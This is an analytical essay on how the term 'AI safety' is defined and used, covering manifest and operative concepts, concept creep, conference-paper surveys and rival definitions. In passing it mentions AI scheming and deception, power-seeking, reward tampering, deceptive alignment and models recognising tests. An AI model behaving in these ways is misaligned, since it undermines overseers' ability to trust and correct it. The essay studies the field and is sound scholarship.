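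They explain the choice by comparing the everyday concept of chance with the mathematical concept of a probability measure. A probability measure *P* assigns numbers to events under three rules:

- *P*(*A*) ≥ 0 for every event *A*;
- *P*(Ω) = 1, where Ω is the event that some possible outcome or other occurs;
- if no two of the events *A*₁, *A*₂, … can occur together, the probability that one of them occurs is *P*(*A*₁) + *P*(*A*₂) + …

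The everyday and statistical concepts of probability can conflict. If an ideal spinning pointer is equally likely to stop anywhere on a circle, the probability that it stops at any exact point is zero, yet it has to stop somewhere. In everyday speech, "zero chance" means that something can't happen, so an analyst of the everyday concept would treat the pointer as a counterexample to the statistical one. Statisticians accept the result because they can use the rules that produce it to prove theorems they need, such as the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent trials approaches its expected value.

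Under the definition that Gabriel and colleagues constructed, an AI assistant is an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. If a user asks for a restaurant table, for example, the assistant might ask what food she likes, check her calendar, search for restaurants, offer her a choice and fill in the booking form. A calculator or translation program does not qualify, because it performs its task in a predetermined way.

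"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" defines assistants by their function instead of their capabilities, and it takes a system's function to be what its developers intend it to do. Suppose a system sends an email that its user would never have approved. If a system had to act in line with its user's expectations to be an assistant, this one would not qualify, and a study of assistants would not cover its mistake. Under the functional definition, the system is an assistant that has malfunctioned, which makes this definition much more useful for studying safety. The definition also leaves out moral requirements. If a system had to promote its user's well-being to count as an assistant, people would have to settle what good assistants do before they could agree on which systems to study.

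Given its purpose, the most damaging counterexample to Gabriel and colleagues' definition would be a system that falls outside it but raises the same ethical questions. A companion chatbot built only for conversation may be one. It arguably does not plan or carry out tasks for anyone, but people can become emotionally dependent on it, and Gabriel and colleagues discuss such dependence at length as one of the dangers of assistants.

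The reference to developers' intentions could also cause trouble in practice. A regulator can more easily test what a system does than find out what its makers intended, and a company could try to avoid rules for assistants by describing its product as something else. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety has a similar advantage and problem. Because it requires only that research aim to reduce harm, it keeps failed safety research in the field, but a funder who applies it has to judge the aims of applicants who know which aims get funded.

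## How is the term "AI safety" used now?

People may define AI safety differently from how they sort research, just as the 8:25 rule at Haslanger's son's school differed from what his teacher did on Wednesdays. Definitions and mission statements are evidence of the manifest concept of AI safety, the one people in the field believe they apply. The research they publish, fund and accept at conferences is evidence of the operative concept, the one that explains how they actually sort research.

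Neither the concept defined by a stated rule nor the operative concept, the one people follow in practice, is automatically the real one. In an example of Haslanger's, a girl arrives two minutes after the bell, while the other children are still hanging up their coats, and her teacher tells an overzealous official that she wasn't tardy. The official can point to the rule and the teacher to ordinary practice. Practice can also vary between classrooms, so there may be no single operative concept. Company laboratories, government institutes and online forums could each have their own operative concept of AI safety.

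### What people say AI safety is

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that helped set the field's early technical agenda, was about "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite it as an early statement of something like their own harm-based definition. The paper's description is narrower than theirs in one respect, because it leaves out deliberate harm done with a well-designed system. It covers hiring software that ranks women lower without its makers intending it, but not a fraudster's use of a voice-cloning program that works as designed.

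More recent definitions usually include misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from AI's effects on society as a whole. Other definitions emphasize catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that Wikipedia's article on AI safety first describes a field concerned with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. The European Network for AI Safety goes further, saying that AI safety is about protecting humanity from uncontrollable AI.

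The companies that build the most capable models publish documents called frontier safety frameworks. A company names a few severe risks, specifies for each one a level of capability that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for that capability and commits to extra safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. According to Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, these frameworks differ in name and structure but converge on three risks:

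- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over AI systems.

Most frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, so a model that systematically disadvantaged Black applicants for housing or jobs would not trigger their safeguards. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale and refers such cases to an independent ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

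These omissions are fairly weak evidence about what the companies mean by "safety". A company could test for bias under another policy, just as a hospital can leave medication errors out of its fire plan and still treat them as a patient safety issue. The frameworks may still affect what researchers do. Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks determine which tests people build, and that the available tests influence which research gets funded and published.

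### Has the concept of safety crept?

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) suggest that stated definitions now cover so much because of concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's name for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional and repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The concept has since spread horizontally, to new kinds of case such as shunning, online abuse and the behaviour of adults at work, and vertically, to milder cases such as a single unkind act between equals.

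Fearnley and Habli measure concept creep against a baseline from safety science, the discipline behind safety standards in industries such as transport and energy. Safety scientists most commonly define a safe system as one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, where harm to health means death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. Fearnley and Habli chose this baseline because many researchers see AI safety as an extension of safety science, international engineering standards already use the definition, and safety scientists broadly agree on it.

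In AI, the meaning of "safety" has spread horizontally from this baseline to include systemic injustice and existential risk. The British government's discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit listed bias and disruption to labour markets among the harms to assess. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wanted a definition broad enough to cover poor working conditions in the AI supply chain. The meaning has also spread vertically to include emotional wellbeing. Some researchers want safety tests for language models to cover offensive language and effects on users' mental health.

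On this account, the hiring study and the takeover paper both concern harms that safety didn't originally cover. That is plausible for the hiring study, but less so for the takeover paper. An AI takeover that killed everyone would harm human health, and death has always been a central concern of safety science. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risks also include the loss of human agency and of people's ability to shape their future. These concerns are new, but they are only part of why people worry about a takeover.

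The history is also doubtful. Creep implies that AI safety started from the engineers' concept and widened, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that people have defined AI safety in terms of catastrophe for as long as the phrase has existed. If so, two groups used the same word for different concepts, and including existential risk did not expand the concept of AI safety. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular. Their evidence is also mainly quotations, which show that some institutions use a broad concept but not how many do, or since when.

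They don't say whether the expansion is good overall, but they see two benefits. The first is better risk assessment. Assessors who think of safety as a technical property might check only a model's data and design, while a broader concept encourages them to consider the people who use the model and how different risks interact. The second is more specific safety cases. A safety case, a method the British nuclear industry developed more than sixty years ago, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Because "safe" has become less specific and can now refer to injury, misinformation or distress, a developer who writes a safety case has to say which harms it covers and who would bear the remaining risk.

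Broad use of the term has caused conflict within the field. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and help laid-off workers keep their jobs. Some researchers object to including existential risk, partly because they don't want to be associated with the movements that promote concern about it. Fearnley and Habli also warn of safetywashing, the practice of presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. A company whose new model makes fewer factual mistakes can more easily call this a safety advance if "safety" covers nearly everything people want from a model.

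### What the leading conferences publish

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the operative concept of AI safety is narrower than the definitions many researchers would endorse. But much of their evidence consists of other definitions and mission statements, so it mainly shows that the manifest concept varies. Some of their evidence is about usage. For example, they note that the AI researcher Samuel Bowman uses "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably, which would be strange if he thought biased hiring software was a central case.

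Silva and Oduro looked at publications instead. They collected the titles and abstracts of papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 at ten leading conferences, four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. After they dropped 54 papers without a usable abstract, 69,290 remained. Only 2.5% of these came from the ethics conferences.

They used language models to sort the papers because keywords are unreliable. "Alignment", for instance, can refer to human values or to lining up two images. The models followed definitions of four classes:

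- **AI ethics:** research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions;
- **AI safety:** research on how highly capable systems work and on how to keep them aligned, under human control and safe from misuse, including research on catastrophic risk;
- **Reliability:** research on robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or deployed models;
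- **General machine learning:** everything else.

Silva and Oduro based their definition of safety on company frameworks and the field's research agendas. They knew that the *International AI Safety Report* used a broader one, but they wanted to study the definition that determines when companies act.

In the first stage, a model assigned each paper to one class. If unsure, it was instructed to choose ethics or safety, so that the second stage could remove any mistakes. This left 8,374 papers. In the second stage, a related model reread these abstracts with longer instructions and judged whether ethics or safety was the paper's main goal, one of several equal goals or only a side note. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which it was a side note and kept 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety. The second model also recorded each paper's topic, methods and evidence, and any harm to people that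 the abstract mentioned.

To check the labels, they ran both stages on samples of the papers with a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper after the first stage. In the second stage, they agreed 85% of the time on whether ethics or safety was central enough, and also 85% of the time on whether the abstract mentioned harm to people. These two results are not equally good, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *A* is the observed rate of agreement and *C* is the rate expected by chance, then

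κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

Kappa was 0.70 for mentions of harm but only 0.46 for centrality. *A* was 0.85, so *C* was about 0.50 for harm and 0.72 for centrality. Most papers passed the centrality test, so two models that mostly answered "pass" would often agree by chance. One of the researchers also judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed and agreed with the original label in 96 cases, but this check could not detect papers that both models got wrong.

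Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Most of the growth came after 2023, when there were 160. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, and safety overtook them in 2025. Sorting errors are unlikely to explain so large an increase, especially as the papers that passed the first stage alone show the same trend.

The two groups of papers also differ in their methods and in what they say about harm:

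| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---:|---:|
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| analyse the internals of models | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| design attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| include a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The method accounts for some of the gap between 11% and 78%. The definition of ethics already required research on harms to people and groups. The model was also instructed not to count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so an abstract that warned only of human extinction would count as mentioning no harm to people. Still, 37% of the safety abstracts didn't describe any harm. Safety abstracts tend to describe what a model does wrong, such as producing a harmful output, but seldom mention who would suffer from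 it.

Interpretability (working out how models process information), red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about the dangers most prominent in company frameworks and public warnings. Of these, 14 are about scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 about tests for dangerous capabilities, two about control and one about biological risk. Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophic risks used to argue publicly for the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research.

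The 1.3% is the share of papers on these topics, though, not the share written to prevent a catastrophe. Each paper got one main topic, so a paper on reading a model's internal states to detect deception might be filed under interpretability. The sample also left out preprints, workshops, company reports and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which might include many tests for dangerous capabilities. The 761 interpretability papers may have been motivated by concern about catastrophe, concern about biased software or just scientific curiosity, and the topic labels can't distinguish these aims.

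### Whose harm counts?

Silva and Oduro wanted to test a claim about whom AI safety is meant to protect. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white, well-off man as if he stood for all humanity and defines others as less than fully human. They think the definition of AI safety works similarly and determines "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias".

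They derived three predictions from this view and said in advance what would contradict them. They predicted that research on racial harm would not appear where safety research does, that safety researchers would rely on measurements of models rather than evidence from people, and that papers would describe racial harm as bias even when safety measures had caused it. All three predictions held. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as a feature of a dataset, and none named Black communities. Of 254 papers focused on race, three used safety vocabulary to describe the harm.

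The definitions partly produced this result, because they classified most work on social bias in language models as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and rely on measures they consider independent of the labels. One of these, how often safety papers mention race, isn't really independent, since the definitions had already excluded most research on racial bias from the safety class. The vocabulary measure is better because it reflects how researchers described the harm. Several papers had found that filters for toxic language, or the training meant to align models, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These were faults in safety methods, but the researchers presented them as problems of ethics.

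The findings support the claim that researchers treat racial harm as a separate subject from safety. The reason is harder to establish. Silva and Oduro say that people distinguish catastrophe from bias by who is harmed, not by how severe the harm is. People who make this distinction usually say it is based on severity. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for example, told *Rolling Stone* that machines overtaking people was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

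Silva and Oduro answer that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it, and that anti-Black racism, which people used to justify slavery and colonialism, is itself catastrophic. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks racism is always a minor harm. But to compare biased AI with an AI takeover, we also need to know how much harm AI is likely to add to existing racism. We can't use the counts to decide between the two explanations, because they record which harms the abstracts mention, not how severe those harms are. A better test would compare how researchers classify equally severe harms that fall on different groups.

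### A different sample, a different field

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research and found a field that looks much more like ordinary engineering. They searched two large databases for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", then added papers connected to 11 influential works, for a total of 2,783 candidates. They excluded papers that did not show a clear need for safe AI or that were useful in only one application, and kept 383.

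Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled photographs in an image classifier's training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as a system tampering with its own reward signal, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology. They worry that equating it with existential risk will exclude researchers who approach safety from other angles, mislead the public and turn people who doubt such risks against safety measures in general.

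The word "robust" probably had a large effect on these findings, because it is common in research on noisy data. The search also ended in November 2023, before most of the growth that Silva and Oduro recorded. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that it left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where some communities do much of their thinking about safety.

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat et al., 2024) studies those communities through forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. It describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Many of the community's ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is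 a moral priority.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate how people join the AI safety community with an imaginary computer science student who reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a student group and decides to work on the risks of AI. She takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. She learns which problems matter from what other members read, discuss and reward, without anyone having to give her a definition of AI safety. Ahmed and colleagues say that practitioners are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events", so the concept she picks up is likely to be close to the catastrophic-risk definition.

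This is better evidence of an operative concept than a mission statement would be, but only for this community. The researchers chose to study people drawn together by ideas about existential risk and excluded the AI ethics community, so their subjects could be expected to care about catastrophe. The study is more informative about how the concept spreads when members take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

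### Why counting can't choose the definition

A paper on training a classifier with wrongly labelled photographs belongs to the largest group of AI safety papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. Silva and Oduro would probably put it under reliability, so it wouldn't count as AI safety. Both teams could read the paper correctly and agree about everything in it, because they differ only in their definition of AI safety.

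To measure how much the definition of safety matters, Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had sorted papers from overlapping conferences for a study of research networks. Silva and Oduro agreed with 81% of the 2,091 ethics labels. But they agreed with only 27% of the 1,882 safety labels, which Roytburg and Miller had assigned using a broader definition. They classed another 31% of those 1,882 papers as reliability and most of the rest as general machine learning.

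A sample of papers can depend on an unstated definition. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. They took all the ethics papers from two ethics conferences, and the safety papers from their earlier review and a list of laboratories and researchers known for safety work. They found that ethics research concentrated on injustice and tangible harms, while safety research mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI capabilities, though both were concerned with transparency and weak governance. But their ethics sample leaves out work presented at general machine learning conferences, such as a study of hiring bias, and Silva and Oduro found that about two-thirds of ethics papers appear at such conferences. Several of the chosen laboratories specialise in long-term risk, which will also have affected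 what safety research seemed to be about.

Surveys have the same problem. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that 68% of machine learning researchers wanted the field to give AI safety more priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey from 2016. The later survey defined AI safety for respondents as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. The paper warns that some of the increase may come from a difference in definitions.

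One could avoid defining the term by giving researchers short descriptions of projects, including the hiring study and the takeover paper, and asking which ones are AI safety. But someone would still have to choose the researchers, and regular users of the AI Alignment Forum might sort the projects very differently from people who attend ethics conferences. Treating either group as the real AI safety researchers would already assume a view of the field's boundaries. Haslanger didn't face this problem in her school example because everyone there knew who the teacher was.

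Counts are still useful for checking how much present research a proposed definition would reclassify, which topics it would bring together and how far researchers already follow it. Silva and Oduro plan to release their labels, so anyone who prefers a broader concept can add the reliability papers to the safety papers and count again. The new total would be as correct as the old one, but a foundation couldn't use either to decide whether it ought to let the hiring team apply.

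## Which definition best explains what AI safety research has in common?

Counting papers can't settle which definition to adopt, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini start from what a concept of AI safety is for. They give it two purposes. It should explain what makes the central research programmes of AI safety parts of one field, and it should help to reduce the harm that AI systems cause. They judge three definitions by these purposes:

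- **Harm-based:** a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.
- **Catastrophic-risk:** AI safety is exclusively or primarily about catastrophic harms from future AI systems.
- **Engineering:** safety engineering has its own distinctive methods, and work belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies them to AI.

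The word "development" in the harm-based definition extends it to harms that occur before anyone uses a system, such as the environmental damage from training it. The engineering definition has to mention methods, because if it only required the same goal as safety engineering, it would be the same as the harm-based definition.

The argument about explanation depends mainly on which research each definition covers, while the argument about reducing harm depends on how each definition would affect research and policy.

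### One aim, many methods

Anomaly detection is technical work on recognising inputs that a system wasn't built to handle. For example, a program that analyses chest X-rays should reject a scan of a knee instead of trying to interpret it. Theories of power-seeking are mostly philosophy. They start from the idea that money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI system might have reason to acquire them whatever its designers intended.

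These two kinds of research share no methods and hardly any evidence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that they belong to one field because both aim to prevent harm from AI. The same explanation covers scalable oversight, research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In one proposed method, debate, an AI system answers a question and a copy of it challenges the answer. A supervisor who can't check the answer directly may still be able to judge which side argued better.

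Medicine has this kind of unity, since surgeons, epidemiologists and drug chemists work in very different ways but all try to prevent or treat illness. In *Artificial Intelligence*, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use the harm-based definition to organise a survey of research that includes scalable oversight, interpretability and attempts to give AI systems ethical principles. The definition therefore seems workable, although the survey isn't independent support for it, since Kirk-Giannini co-wrote both papers.

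### What the catastrophic-risk definition leaves out

Most technical research on AI safety consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers try to make models resist inputs designed to fool them, train models on human judgments of their answers, and study how models process information. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that nothing in this research is specific to future systems or to catastrophes. A definition that required a link to future catastrophes would exclude a lot of research that people in the field treat as central.

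Their best example is that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. Someone who studied only the more catastrophic output would miss this common cause. They also argue that some catastrophic risks are larger versions of familiar ones. For instance, AI could permanently deprive people of political power by doing more of the same damage to democratic processes that researchers already study.

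A shared cause doesn't put two problems in the same field. Cigarettes cause both lung cancer and house fires, but oncologists and fire investigators work in different fields. The example of hate speech and bombs is convincing because the remedies are also the same. A developer can remove both kinds of text from the training data, train the model to refuse requests for either and filter both out of its answers. Someone who improves one of these methods for hate speech has probably improved it for bombs. The problems studied in the hiring study and the takeover paper share neither a cause nor a remedy, so only the aim of the research connects them.

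Defenders of the catastrophic-risk definition can count more of the experimental research as AI safety than this suggests, because researchers can use present models to prepare for future ones. Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching" experiments for this purpose. In these experiments, the model knows more about a subject, such as medicine, than its supervisor but less than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good answers out of the model, and the expert checks the answers. A method that succeeds might also work on later models that know more than any expert.

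If the experimenters want to prepare for such models, their work is AI safety research even on the catastrophic-risk definition. But that definition would exclude a second team that ran the same experiment to help patients get better advice from today's chatbots. The two teams would read each other's papers and use each other's results, so separating them explains nothing about the research.

### Is AI safety a branch of engineering?

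Safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and then reduce the risk. Much AI safety research fits this description. Researchers who study reward misspecification, for example, identify hazards by looking for cases in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed an approach inspired by safety engineering to bring together researchers in AI ethics and AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini read this proposal as suggesting the engineering definition.

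They object that the definition excludes research that doesn't use engineering methods. This includes theories of power-seeking, philosophical work on alignment and proposals to license models according to how much computing power their training takes. On strict readings, the three definitions sort four pieces of research like this:

| | Harm-based | Catastrophic-risk | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
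| Anomaly detection for a present system | Yes | Only if it aims to prevent a future catastrophe | Yes |
| The takeover paper | Yes | Yes | No |
| A licensing scheme to prevent AI catastrophes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The hiring study | Yes | No | Yes |

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) defend the engineers' meaning of "safety" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established safety terms and methods with vague alternatives. Engineers call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk. Society therefore has to decide how much risk is tolerable for a particular use before engineers can show that the system stays within that limit.

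Engineers often express such limits as safety integrity levels. A safeguard at level 3, for example, fails between 0.01% and 0.1% of the times it is needed. Suppose the pressure in a chemical plant rises dangerously ten times a year, and each rise would cause an explosion unless a valve opened. If the valve fails one time in a thousand, the expected number of explosions is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. People can then argue about whether that rate is acceptable, which they can't do for a company's claim that its model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" if the company gives no probability and doesn't define "catastrophe".

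Khlaaf and Myers West also object to testing general-purpose models in the abstract. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that an aircraft is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it got through testing without crashing. They think safety arguments for advanced AI rely too heavily on evidence gathered just before release.

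These are good reasons to demand engineering methods before an AI system controls a weapon or a power station, but much weaker reasons to define the field by those methods. Khlaaf and Myers West mainly ask when a system is safe, and research can belong to the field without showing that any system is safe. Similarly, a drug trial with no control group is still medical research, though it may be poor research.

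The engineering definition may also cover more theory than Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow. Feakins and colleagues write an example safety argument about deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, and they accept qualitative reasoning as a way to assess risk. By that standard, the takeover paper could count as identifying a hazard. Feakins and colleagues also count research on teams and organisational culture as part of safety science, so some governance research might qualify too. But each addition makes the methods less distinctive. If any careful argument that an AI system might do harm counts as hazard identification, the engineering definition covers nearly the same research as the harm-based one, and the aim of that research explains most of what it has in common.

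A weaker view avoids this difficulty. *Safety Engineering*, a textbook chapter, treats AI safety within the broader context of safety engineering to draw lessons from aeroplanes and nuclear power plants. Anyone who accepts the harm-based definition can accept this view too.

### Could the definition be broader?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broader definition would also do worse. It would have to include research that isn't aimed at reducing harm, and they find it hard to see what would then unify the field. They also answer the worry that their own definition already includes everything, by listing research on AI and values that it leaves out:

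- work on power and legitimacy;
- work on accountability whose main goal is justice for people whom AI systems have harmed;
- work on transparency that treats an explanation as valuable in itself;
- work on how AI could help people to flourish, for instance through new forms of political representation.

Transparency can be separate from harm reduction. Suppose a bank's algorithm rejects a loan applicant, and the bank tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned £3,000 more. This helps her understand the decision and perhaps challenge it, but it may not help anyone improve the algorithm.

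The list is open to challenge because one could describe most of these problems as harms. Someone who never gets justice has arguably suffered a further harm, and so has someone who lives under an illegitimate power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also count research on private concentrations of power as AI safety. Their best defence is a distinction they draw in a footnote. AI safety researchers mostly take for granted that some outcome is harmful and study how to prevent it, while other researchers study whether the outcome is harmful. A proposal to limit a company's power would then be AI safety research, but a paper on whether that power is legitimate would not. Many papers do both, but this matters less because Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to several fields.

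A broader field might also be unified. "Research aimed at making AI good for people" names a single aim and would cover everything on the list. But it tells us very little about a project, which could be about preventing a disaster or designing a better AI piano tutor.

Defenders of narrower definitions can make the same complaint about the harm-based one. We can infer hardly anything about a project's methods or likely difficulties from the fact that it aims to reduce harm from AI. If we also know that it is about AI systems that might deceive their overseers, we can infer quite a lot more, for instance that its tests may fail if a system recognises them as tests. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say their definition has the ideal level of generality, but they don't show why more unity is worth this loss of information.

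One possible reply is that "medical research" also conveys little about methods, but people still know from it what success would be. They use narrower terms such as "cardiology" when they want to be more specific. Similarly, people can ask which harm an AI safety project addresses, how likely and severe that harm is, and how the project would reduce it. The main reason to limit the definition to harm, rather than include everything good that AI might do, is that hardly anyone would call the piano tutor AI safety research.

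### What does "aimed at" mean?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't specify what makes research "aimed at" reducing harm. It could be the researcher's motive, the project's design or its effect. Design works best as the criterion, though it is hard to apply to research that people do out of curiosity.

Suppose a researcher works out how a language model adds numbers, only because she finds it interesting. Two years later, another team uses her method to detect when models are lying. If the aim of research is its author's motive, her paper was never AI safety research. If the aim is the effect, her paper became AI safety research two years after she published it, and no funder could have known beforehand that it would. If the aim depends on the project's design, her paper counts only if the project included a plan for using its results to reduce harm. It had no such plan, so under this definition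 it was basic science that safety researchers later found useful.

This result is awkward because a colleague who ran the same experiments to detect lying would be inside the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticise the catastrophic-risk definition for separating papers with similar experiments according to how their authors frame them, but their own definition does the same. One solution is to look at research programmes instead of single projects. Interpretability research as a whole helps people to predict and control models, so a project that contributes to it could count whatever its author intended. The first purpose concerns programmes, so this approach would fit it better than the present definition, which concerns projects.

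Suppose a company improves a program that recommends drug doses, because hospitals will pay more for one that makes fewer dangerous mistakes. The motive is profit, but the work is still safety research, just as developing better brakes is safety work even if a carmaker does it to sell more cars. Other work on reliability is harder to classify. If the company only raises the program's average accuracy, it will probably prevent some harm, but so would many other improvements in AI.

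Silva and Oduro kept general gains in reliability out of their safety class. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that received feedback from more than 100 people at a meeting in May 2026, focuses on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". A more precise test is to ask what a team would have done differently if preventing harm had not been one of its goals. A team that wants to prevent overdoses will search for rare, dangerous errors and may accept lower average accuracy to avoid them, while a team that only wants a higher score has no reason to do either.

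Work on preventing theft raises a different problem, because many people separate safety from security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and is concerned with settings without an adversary. Habli classes malicious harm as a security event. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) draws a similar line and gives aviation as an example of safety and airports as an example of security.

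On the harm-based definition, protecting a company's model from thieves is safety research if it reduces harm from AI. Keeping the model from thieves who could use it to design weapons would therefore count. Protecting it only to keep trade secrets would not, because the company would lose money from the theft itself, not from anything the AI system did. Similarly, car theft is a matter of car safety only if the thief might drive dangerously. The harm-based definition seems better than a strict line between accidents and attacks, which would divide research that belongs together. For example, the same filter can stop both a terrorist and a curious teenager from getting instructions for a bomb.

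### Does a milder catastrophic-risk definition survive?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the catastrophic-risk definition as the view that AI safety is "exclusively or primarily" about catastrophes, but their argument about excluded research mainly counts against "exclusively". Many people hold a milder view. *Safe AI and Moral AI*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, calls an AI system safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people, and adds that avoiding extinction and other large catastrophes is particularly important. The corresponding definition of the field would be research aimed at reducing harm from AI, especially catastrophic harm. This definition includes the research on robustness and interpretability, and even the hiring study.

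"Especially" might only express a priority. The milder definition would then cover the same research as the harm-based one, and its defenders would disagree with Harding and Kirk-Giannini about which harms matter most, not about what AI safety is. Or it might mean that research is more central to the field the more it concerns catastrophes. This would help explain why many researchers treat the takeover paper as a clear case of AI safety and the hiring study as a marginal one, which the harm-based definition doesn't explain.

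Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the field's history explains it. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* says that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. The post interprets this as an effort to make their concern more respectable by grouping it with problems such as self-driving car crashes. It would not be surprising if extinction then remained the field's central concern. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could add that a definition need not mention what is typical, just as biologists don't include small size or flight in the definition of a bird, even though most people think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

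This is a good answer to the question of what all AI safety research has in common, but the milder definition is probably better for predicting which papers a safety workshop will accept.

### Harm and acceptable risk

Safety engineers could object that the harm-based definition defines harm too broadly and ignores acceptable risk, which Habli includes in the definition of AI safety. If the field covered only the harms that safety engineers have traditionally considered, such as injury and property damage, it would exclude the hiring study, even though that study tests a system much as an engineer might.

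Not everyone who writes about the safety of engineered systems accepts this restriction. *Safety*, a chapter in a textbook on machine learning in software, counts stress, financial loss, poverty and polarisation as harms. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, combines a broad definition of safety, as the absence of harm to people or the environment, with limits on acceptable risk for each sector. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, ask whether safety engineers can realistically address such a wide range of harms. If the obstacle is that engineers lack suitable methods for these harms, they have a reason to specialise, but not a reason to say that people who have such methods are working on something other than safety.

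The point about acceptable risk is harder to answer. The harm-based definition sets no threshold, but some important safety engineering research is about how much harm to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West describe the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who studied which risks a society will tolerate. For nuclear power, he recommended a limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, which he thought was similar to the risks people accept in everyday life.

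Suppose someone does similar research on medical AI and concludes that regulators are too strict, because a program they have banned would injure a few patients but cure many more. Safety engineers would recognise this as safety research. But the researcher intends the regulators to follow the advice, and if they do, AI will cause more harm than it did before.

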